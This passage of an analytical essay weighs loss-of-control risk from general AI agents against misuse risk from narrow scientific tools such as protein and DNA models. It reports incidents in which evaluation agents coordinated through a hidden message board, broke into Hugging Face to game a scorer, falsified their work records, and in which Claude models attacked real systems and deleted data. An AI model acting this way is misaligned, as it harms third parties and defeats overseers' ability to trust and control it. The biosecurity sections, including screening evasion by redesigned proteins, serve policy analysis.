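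Agents do worse in ordinary work than METR's figures might suggest. Of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users. The overall rate of 46% implies a horizon of a little under three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a researcher's tasks often depend on knowledge of earlier work.

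In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same OpenAI data to argue that forecasters greatly overestimate agents. He finds that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

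These are good reasons to doubt that agents will soon replace researchers, but weaker reasons to think they are harmless. An employer needs an agent that works nearly every time, while a break-in may need only one success among hundreds of attempts. A well-funded lab can run thousands of agents at once.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike AlphaFold, general agents can do part of the work of building their successors. Tom Davidson describes the resulting loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better models add research labour to the total research effort, which then produces better models. If the loop is strong enough, progress speeds up even when computing power is fixed.

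Suppose each unit of progress in general AI makes agents useful enough to produce a further *r* units. The total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. If *r* is 0.2, a unit of progress becomes 1.25 units, and if *r* is 0.5, it becomes two. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. No one has a reliable value for *r*, but it should be close to zero for a scientific tool such as a protein model. The change in risk from another dollar for general AI, *g*, must therefore include the risk from later models it helps produce. The multiplier also applies to the benefits, including any safety research the agents do.

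There is some evidence that the loop has started. METR investigated Anthropic and found that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement. Outsiders cannot check the finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

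Davidson takes the doubling as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that runaway progress will follow. A shortage of computing power for testing ideas could still slow researchers later. Some of the recent acceleration may also have come from discoveries that made progress easier for everyone.

Faster AI research leaves less time to find faults in one generation of models before the next arrives. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Protein models do little to speed up AI research, though a narrow tool that designed better AI chips would.

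### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in began with a routine test. On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI called highly persistent. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some exercises were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness did not provide a way in.

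Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents, usually those given impossible exercises, had discovered a way to leave each other messages. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on.

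The agents were all trying to get a passing score. Within hours they worked out how to produce flags without doing the exercises, but they inferred that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and to a lesser extent to steal answers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in.

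The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the attack to help the group's work on cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own exercises to run experiments that the others could learn from. A developer who looked only for selfish agents would have missed this kind of failure.

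At least a fifth of the agents studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records contained passages that agents had successfully falsified, all on a small scale. Wherever the investigators saw a reason for this, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. But people use the same records to supervise agents, so falsifying them would weaken human control whatever the purpose.

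The investigators had about 1,300 full transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their main figures are approximate, and their account of motive relies on the models' stated reasoning, which is not always faithful. They did not examine a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over the break-in.

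### Claude in real systems

Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, each with a single copy of Claude working alone for between 10 and 34 hours. In each run, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a flag, and the same outside partner built all the exercises. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were within bounds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what each model did.

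| Model | Runs | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
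| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into accounts unrelated to the exercise | Misread the evidence at first, and stopped once it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic first treated these cases mainly as operational failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three in July. At the time, the company thought Claude had attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also misaligned, meaning they behaved in ways their developer did not intend. It pointed to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps working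 on a task even when that could cause harm.

Experiments on Mythos 5 led to the change. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. They also restarted the original run from several points with stronger hints that it was not a simulation. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued in most reruns.

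Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic was judging its own products, although METR has agreed to investigate independently. But the agents pursued an assigned task far past its proper limits, as other agents did at Hugging Face. Bengio argues that almost any goal can give a system reasons to gain access and control, so the goal need not be sinister.

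Anthropic believes correct configuration would have prevented these four incidents. Other incidents would still have happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. OpenAI's agents found ways around the isolation that was supposed to contain them.

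### Similar generality, different conduct

General-purpose agents can behave very differently in the same situation. Anthropic tested several of its models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

All three models are general-purpose and were working as agents, so generality and autonomy do not alone determine how a system behaves. Neither does who developed it. Training probably accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, but in a separate test, adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced such reasoning. An investor who moved money from a careless developer of general-purpose models to a careful one might reduce the risk of loss of control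 without funding any scientific tools.

Even a very low rate of misconduct would be limited reassurance. If a lab ran 10,000 agents and 1% of them cheated, about 100 agents would be cheating. The agents at Hugging Face also did not act independently, and a few that found a way to cheat could involve hundreds of others. Severity matters too, since faking a test result is much less serious than entering another company's servers.

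Good conduct in tests may not carry over to real use either. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave as it did. In the simulated version of the incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using their lower rate of harmful actions to predict how they would behave on real systems.

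### Autonomy, access and faulty tests

The 2026 incidents happened when highly capable agents could act for a long time, could reach outside systems and were given badly designed tests. Anthropic's models were also running without the safeguards the company applies to its released products, and they had been instructed to attack something. An office worker who asks Claude to summarise a contract creates none of these conditions.

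The risk from an agent can be written as the chance that it meets such conditions multiplied by the chance that it then does harm. In its first search, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Yet when researchers recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm in most attempts. Incidents can be rare because dangerous conditions are rare, even if the model behaves badly when they arise.

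More money can raise or lower both factors, because it pays for more agents, longer runs and wider access, but also for better isolation, training and monitoring. Anthropic eventually searched some 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, which a company with little money could not easily have done. The incidents support a positive *g* for loss of control wherever spending expands what agents can do faster than it improves the means of controlling them, but they do not establish that every dollar for general AI adds to the danger. Anthropic's failure to anticipate its own incidents suggests that spending was expanding what agents could do faster than it was improving control in 2026.

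The agents' generality also contributed to the harm. A narrow, autonomous hacking program could have attempted the same exercises, but it would have struggled to divide work among hundreds of agents, persuade some to sacrifice their own scores, or deal with practical obstacles such as registering an account. General models learn these skills as part of their broader training.

A system that only returns a protein structure could not have done any of this, which is an advantage of narrow scientific tools. AlphaFold cannot look for a message board or choose what to do next. But a chat assistant without tools could not have broken into Hugging Face either. And an AI scientist that uses AlphaFold may not share this advantage, because the general model directing it could be as reckless as Mythos 5.

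The absence of similar incidents with narrow tools does not show that they are safer overall. No one has put them through equivalent tests, and a cheating rate for AlphaFold would mean very little. Harm from a scientific tool would normally come from what people did with its outputs, perhaps months later in a laboratory unknown to the developer. Investigators could reconstruct the agents' misconduct because the agents left long records of their reasoning and actions, whereas someone who downloads a protein model and runs it privately may leave the developer no record.

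## The dangers of narrow scientific tools

A narrow scientific tool can contribute to a disaster without having any goals, because its user supplies the goal. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous is useful both to a chemist who wants to avoid them and to one who wants to make them. The danger such a tool adds depends on what its user could already do without it.

### Ceilings and skill barriers

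In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished the risks of language models from those of biological design tools, his term for models that learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. Language models mainly increase the number of people who can do what experts already do, because they can explain specialist knowledge to beginners and help when an experiment fails. Design tools mainly increase the maximum possible harm, because they may let experts make something that nobody could make before.

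Some biologists think natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and causing severe disease, and Sandbrink feared that design tools could help someone overcome it. He also thought that more predictable weapons might tempt governments. In the 1960s the United States developed biological weapons but left them out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. Sandbrink described most of these risks as speculative and considered terrorism with a designed pathogen unlikely, since very few people want to commit it and the work would take great skill, time and money.

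A simple formula shows how the two effects combine. Let *N* be the number of groups able to carry out a biological attack, *q* the yearly chance that any one of them does so, and *H* the average harm. The expected harm each year is

*N* × *q* × *H*

Assistants mainly increase *N* and design tools mainly increase *H*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistants double *N* and design tools triple *H*. If expected harm starts at 1, assistants alone raise it to 2, tools alone raise it to 3, and both together raise it to 6. The tools therefore add 2 units of expected harm without assistants and 4 with them. So for biological misuse, *s* (the change in risk from another dollar for scientific tools) grows as general AI improves. The formula overstates the combined effect if beginners can't use the most advanced designs even with an assistant's help.

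Sandbrink expected the distinction to weaken. Design tools could lower the skill barrier if their designs worked without laboratory testing, and language models might one day design biological agents better than specialised tools do. The second change has begun. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude has designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that laboratory experiments confirmed they work. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, with a plug-in that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

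The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for frontier labs, concludes that agents working with biological tools may both lower the barrier and raise the ceiling. Sandbrink's distinction still describes what a protein model adds on its own, but it no longer supports the assumption that money for general AI affects only beginners. A fair comparison therefore has to count some of the higher ceiling in *g* as well as in *s*.

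### Toxic molecules and designed viruses

An early warning came from drug discovery. A model that proposes medicines must be able to recognise poisons in order to avoid them. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how researchers had such a model search for toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, including known and new toxic agents. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof.

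The list contained predictions, and anyone wanting a weapon would still have had to make a substance, confirm its effects and find a way to spread it. But the example shows that making such tools safer can make them less useful. Without the ability to predict toxicity, the model would be less dangerous if misused but also worse at finding safe medicines.

In 2025, researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses in the laboratory. Earlier models had designed single proteins or small groups of genes, so this was a considerable advance. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and doctors may be able to use them against bacteria that resist antibiotics.

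The experiment is weaker evidence about human pathogens. The researchers started from a small natural phage, and a later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that Evo 2's working designs stayed close to known relatives. Designing a virus that can reproduce is also different from designing one that spreads between people, makes them ill and evades their immune systems. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study as of September 2026 had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in laboratory tests.

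### Screening DNA orders

To turn a biological design on a computer into a physical agent, someone usually needs synthetic DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and investigate close matches. This method can miss dangerous orders because two proteins can do the same job even if their sequences differ considerably.

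In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could exploit that weakness. They used openly available design software to produce altered versions of proteins of concern and found that existing screening programs could not reliably detect them. The test covered more than 75,000 variants and four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*.

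The team then worked with the industry to fix the programs. The engineering news site GlobalSpec reports that the updated versions caught 97% of the variants most likely to keep their harmful function. That figure does not cover the rest of the 75,000 variants. All the variants were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked.

The repair is an example of protection catching up with a danger. Wittmann and the Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz described the problem in a technical report in October 2023. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, after screening companies had begun using the patches. The defence took no more than two years to develop, which is fast compared with a vaccine for a difficult disease. But future design tools may require further repairs.

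Better screening software helps only when companies screen their orders. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* notes that American screening rules cover federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. In February 2026, US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require suppliers to screen orders and verify customers. Teran reports a criticism that the bill relies on matching known sequences, which is less effective against sequences redesigned with AI. Checking customers' identities would still help, because it does not depend on recognising the design. Benchtop machines that make DNA could weaken both checks unless manufacturers build screening into them.

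### Few safeguards and wide access

Most developers of biological models take no documented precautions against misuse. Villalobos and Atanasov of Epoch AI catalogued more than 360 such models in 2025 and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards, although the most capable models tended to have more. Epoch AI later compiled a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% had safeguards. The two collections cover different models, so the similar percentages do not establish that practice stayed the same.

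The later database also includes frontier language models, which account for more than half of the models with safeguards. Epoch AI found some protection in 95% of the language models, compared with 1.4%, or about 17, of the other biological models. An assistant's developer can block dangerous questions and answers as people use it. Developers who protected biological models more often altered the model after its initial training or left dangerous sequences out of the training data.

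Neither approach is dependable. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left viruses that infect people out of its training data, but other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. Chan and colleagues point out the deeper problem that a model of DNA or proteins has no representation of its user's intentions. Researchers can teach a chat assistant to decline a request for a weapon, but a protein model receives a sequence or a set of measurements, and the same input may come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

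Safeguards therefore have to include control over who can use a tool. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* calls this managed access, which can range from free downloads to a service open only to approved researchers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, monitor how people use the model or stop them from removing its protections. Epoch AI found that about 23% of the models in its later database had open weights and 58% had open code for running them.

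Low safeguard rates matter less for tools that can do little harm. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index that tried to identify the tools that matter most. The researchers found 1,131 tools, shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier, and chose 57 to assess in detail (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They scored each one on its potential for misuse, its maturity and how easily people could get it.

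| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The researchers deliberately picked advanced tools, so their results don't imply that nearly a quarter of all biological models are dangerous. A red rating also means that a tool has worrying abilities, not that anyone has used it to cause harm. Chan and colleagues report the more troubling finding that eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open-source. The index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could obtain it, so developers evidently were not restricting the more dangerous tools more tightly than the others.

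Who funds a biological model may affect who can use it. Universities produce most publicly documented biological models, and many academic biologists expect one another to share their work. Isomorphic Labs, by contrast, gives outsiders no access to its latest models, Teran reports. Another billion dollars for Isomorphic might therefore create less opportunity for misuse than the same sum spent on openly released models. It would also give regulators less information about what the models can do and leave more power with a large company. Private investors also fund open models, such as Boltz.

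### Compute thresholds miss biological tools

Rules for advanced AI often apply only above a certain amount of training compute. This works reasonably well for general-purpose models, because more compute usually makes them more capable and only a few companies can afford the largest runs. It works less well for biological tools, because more compute doesn't usually make them more capable and more than a few organizations can afford the largest runs.

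The 2023 American executive order on AI required reports on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set a lower limit of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that only one biological sequence model in Epoch's database exceeded the lower limit. Larger models followed, including Evo 2, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

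Even the lower limit would have missed important tools. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for Evo 2, a run of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $170,000, and AlphaFold 2's compute would cost about $5,000. A university department could afford either. Both also require too little compute for export controls on advanced chips to have much effect.

A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous tools, but also many harmless ones, because training compute is a poor indicator of what a model has learned. Developers also adapt existing models. About one in five models in Epoch AI's later database started from another model, most often one from the ESM2 family. The adaptation that makes a model hazardous may use very little compute and take place in a different country from the original training.

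The executive order had another gap. A language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could have learned from every known protein sequence and still fallen below the limit for general models. The limit for biological models would not have applied either, because proteins would have made up only a minority of the training data.

The EU's AI Act leaves most biological tools outside its rules for several reasons. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Evo 2 used less than a quarter of that, and would not ordinarily count as general-purpose anyway. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, adds that the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include biological weapons capabilities, and that its exemption for scientific research could cover many of these tools.

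Narrow tools are also harder to test for danger than assistants. A tester can check whether a chatbot will reveal something that experts already know, but fully testing a design tool might require creating and studying a dangerous new virus. Halstead therefore recommends that governments begin by reviewing published evidence of what each tool can do. This is much safer, but it will miss abilities that nobody has written about.

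### Laboratory skill, data and scale

Practical laboratory work remains the main obstacle for most would-be attackers. Some of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to help with undocumented adjustments to a procedure but much less with manual dexterity, at least until laboratory robots improved.

Experiments with assistants support the distinction between knowing how to do laboratory work and being able to do it. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, though those with access made modestly more progress. In another study, which used biological tasks done at a computer, beginners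 with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both studies tested assistants with beginners, so they do not show how much a design tool would help an expert. Newer models may also help more in the laboratory than those in the trial did.

A protein model could help a skilled group more than it helps a beginner, but that group would still have to make and test its designs. Testing matters because, as Teran reports, biological models still do poorly at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and on examples unlike their training data. That weakness limits attackers more than it limits drug companies, which can afford to test many designs that fail.

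More computing power may not fix these errors, because suitable data is scarce. Specialised models also beat large, general DNA models on some tasks. A bigger training run is therefore less likely to produce a sudden jump in ability than it is for language models. But a small group with unusually good data could still make a dangerous advance, and a regulator watching only large computing projects would miss it.

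These obstacles may weaken. Teran expects systems that design a molecule, test it automatically and learn from the result to become important within two to five years. Such systems would supply the missing data and some of the missing laboratory skill, and the hazard would then come as much from the automated laboratory as from the model.

### Weather, materials and mathematics

Biology and chemistry dominate the discussion of misuse because their products can injure people directly. Biological agents may be worse because, unlike chemicals, some can multiply after release and spread from person to person. Few other sciences produce anything that could do enormous harm from a small starting quantity. The rankings below are rough judgements about tools that take no actions.

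| Field | A serious possible misuse | What limits the harm | Misuse concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Better timing of a military attack | A forecast does not supply the weapon | Very low |
| Mathematics | Breaking widely used encryption | Few results have this effect, and engineers can replace weak codes, though slowly | Usually low |
| Materials | Improved explosives or weapon parts | Production needs ingredients, equipment and testing | Low to moderate |
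| Chemistry | A new toxic substance | Someone must make enough of it and spread it | Moderate to high |
| Biology | A pathogen that causes a pandemic | Laboratory skill, testing and DNA screening | Low to very high |

The range is widest in biology because its tools do very different things. Chan and colleagues put routine data analysis in their lowest risk tier, ordinary protein design in the middle, and changes that preserve a harmful function while evading screening in the highest. They also raise a tool's rating if its user has access to DNA synthesis or can run experiments automatically. A model that classifies microscope images and one that predicts how viruses escape immunity may both receive funding as AI for biology, but they should not have the same *s*.

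Shifting money from general agents to weather forecasting, or to most work on batteries or solar cells, would add almost no risk of misuse, and better storm warnings would save lives. The trade-off between misuse and loss of control is greatest for models of human viruses, so investors who want safer AI need to choose the scientific field as carefully as the type of system.

### What narrowness guarantees

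Narrowness limits the kinds of harm that the developer of a passive tool has to anticipate. A weather model, for example, will not help anyone design a toxin. This is an advantage for safety if someone assesses the remaining dangers. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's later database had a documented risk assessment before release, and most of those were frontier language models.

Restricting a tool to one field does not limit how much harm it can do within that field. A developer can switch off a misbehaving agent that runs on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw a published virus model or a design that someone has already copied. A narrow tool also may not stay passive, because an agent can operate it. A general assistant with good monitoring may pose less risk of misuse than an openly available biological model, while a weather model poses less than either.

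## Does money for one kind of AI advance the other?

A laboratory may use a protein model and a general agent together, or it may stop using one once the other is good enough. Economists call two products complements if people buy more of one when the other becomes cheaper or better, as with printers and ink, and substitutes if people buy less, as with butter and margarine. Investment in scientific tools takes customers from OpenAI and Anthropic if the tools and general AI are substitutes, and sends them customers if the two are complements.

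A better agent can make improvements to a specialist model more or less valuable, depending on whether a project needs both systems or only one. Suppose a project succeeds only if an agent plans the work well and a specialist model designs a good molecule, and each independently succeeds half the time. The project then succeeds 25% of the time. Improving the specialist model's success rate to 80% would raise this to 40%, a gain of 15 points. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, the same improvement would raise the project's success rate from 45% to 72%, a gain of 27 points. Now suppose either system can do the whole job and the laboratory uses whichever is better. Improving the specialist model would then add 30 points if the agent succeeds half the time, but nothing if it succeeds 90% of the time.

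### Agents that run specialist models

The proteins that Claude designed in 2026 look at first like a general model doing a specialist's job. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, against 15 targets and succeeded against 14. The work has usually taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound in laboratory tests, or 27%, according to Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*

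But Claude relied on specialist models that protein designers already use every day, according to Horsman (2026) in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*. These included RFdiffusion3, which proposes shapes, and ProteinMPNN, which finds amino acid sequences to fit them. Anthropic had also given Claude a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on how to run a design project, including which tools to use and which results to trust. Claude contributed the coordination, which Horsman thinks matters because people who are not protein designers can now order such work in ordinary language. In a later project on scorpion toxins, Anthropic developed the instructions for Claude with a financial research firm, according to Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026).

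Cai and colleagues describe several ways to join a biological model to a language model. An agent can call the biological model like any other program. In the Virtual Lab project, for example, agents used ESM and AlphaFold-Multimer to refine nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Developers can also train the language model to give answers that the biological model scores highly. The language model then learns the biological model's mistakes along with its knowledge. This training lets money spent on a protein model directly improve a general model, and the improvement should last even if nobody connects the two again.

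Companies that make scientific models are planning for such combinations. Isomorphic Labs credits its simulation models, together with its own agents, for progress across its drug candidates, but it said so while announcing a funding round, when it had a strong incentive to praise its technology. Boltz, which sells access to molecular models, is a more informative case. Dogum reports in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that Boltz raised another $110 million in November 2026 and that paying customers' use of its models had grown 50-fold since June. General models improved quickly in those months, so if they had been replacing molecular models, Boltz should have struggled to grow. However, Boltz may have started from a very small base, and its growth could have other causes.

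Agents could come to send Boltz most of its queries, but molecular design will remain a small part of what agents do. Better agents could therefore transform the market for protein models, but improvements in protein models would have little effect on total demand for Claude or ChatGPT.

### Where general models take over

General models have replaced specialised ones most clearly in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. A year later it reached gold with a version of Gemini, its general model. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In theoretical physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6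 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations, for an average of under $3 each. Investors would now have little reason to pay for a narrow model for such calculations.

Mathematics suits general models because people have written so much of it down and a computer can check the answers. Even there, proof-checking software, a narrow tool that takes no actions of its own, confirmed the Navier–Stokes result.

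Biology contains both kinds of problem. Cai and colleagues report that adding a genome model made little difference when a question described a gene and its pathway in words. The language model alone named the resulting disease in 90% of those cases. When the task was to judge raw DNA, attaching the genome model Evo 2 to BioReason's language model helped greatly, raising accuracy to 80%. Nucleotide Transformer, another genome model, raised it only to 61%, so the choice of genome model limited accuracy. Cai and colleagues argue that more reasoning would not remove that limit, because reasoning cannot supply facts that only experiments can provide.

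Specialist models may also remain in use where a general model could do the work, because they are cheaper. *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (2026), an essay by a developer of chemistry simulation software, gives the example of nuclear magnetic resonance, a measurement chemists use to identify molecules. Claude predicts the results about as accurately as two standard programs. Because a small dedicated model runs quickly and is easy to retrain on new data, the developer would still prefer one, much as a person who can do long division still uses a calculator. The developer admits to bias, as an employee of a company that sells such tools to companies that build agents.

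The economics support the developer. If assessing a molecule with a general model cost one cent, assessing a million would cost $10,000. A small model that assessed ten a second on a chip rented at $2.50 an hour would do the same job for about $70. These prices and speeds are invented, but they illustrate why a drug company that screens huge numbers of molecules has good reason to let an agent choose the method and a narrow model do the repetitive part.

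A language model with further scientific training may be a more serious rival to narrow tools. *Speaking the Language of Science* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes LOGOS, a general language model trained further on about 45 billion tokens representing proteins, small molecules, chemical reactions and materials. LOGOS matched or beat specialised models on tasks such as designing a molecule to fit a protein's pocket and working out how to synthesise a compound. Larger versions did better, and the largest has 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues conclude that scientific AI may depend on sharing designs, training methods and computing systems with language models.

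LOGOS could take business from several narrow models at once, but it is still a passive system that returns designs. It also shows that advances in general AI can carry over to scientific tools. ESM2 is an earlier example, since its developers trained it by hiding parts of a sequence, a method they adopted from the language model BERT. Cutting spending on general AI might therefore also slow some scientific tools, even if their own funding stayed the same.

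### The laboratory as a test

General models still perform poorly when they have to run experiments. The largest recent test is AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), a project led by universities in Australia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) describes how the researchers connected seven general models to automated laboratories in Sydney and Singapore. Each model proposed a mixture, machines made and measured it, and the model used the result to choose the next one. Together the models ran 4,079 real experiments in solution chemistry.

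| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Match a colour with four ingredients | 3 of 54 runs met the strict target in Sydney, and 15 runs did in Singapore |
| Match a colour with eight ingredients | None of 54 runs met the strict target |
| Recover after the equipment began to measure out wrong amounts | 12 of 20 runs succeeded |
| Measure out a thick resin | Success fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin became thicker |
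| Reach a target in simulation without entering a forbidden zone | No model passed |

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 41.19. It scored 90.74 when optimising mixtures in simulation but 16.46 in the laboratory. Gemini was best at finding mixtures but failed all three times the equipment went wrong. In one run, Claude noticed that an old recipe now gave a different result, but it kept combining data from before and after the change.

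AISLE is poor evidence that specialised models remain ahead, because all seven models were general. A much smaller experiment compared a general model with a specialised method. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) describes an automated system that mixes dyes until they absorb light in a chosen pattern. The researchers first ran it with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that picks the most promising next experiment from the results so far, then with a language model, which reached the target in fewer rounds. On a larger scale, DeepTech reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins outside cells and cut the production cost by about 40%.

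General models can therefore replace some of the software that chooses experiments, at least when they get many attempts and a clear measure of success. They do worse when the choice requires more judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and compared the agents' next steps with what the laboratories decided. The best agent met 40.8% of the criteria. A one-sentence hint often helped, so the agents seem to have had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it. In *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026), where agents design their own experiments, the strongest agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averages 45.0.

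These weaknesses may not last. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks, such as reading images of bacterial colonies. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. General models seem to be improving quickly at wet-lab work from a low level, but a model that has never learned from DNA sequences needs new data or a specialist's help.

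On balance, the evidence suggests that general-purpose assistants and narrow scientific tools are complements in biology and much of chemistry, but substitutes in mathematics and theoretical physics. Most of the money for scientific tools goes to drug discovery, so the fields where the two are complements matter more to investors.

### A $10 billion example

An invented grant shows how displacement, which draws spending away from general AI, and spillover, which advances it, can pull in opposite directions.

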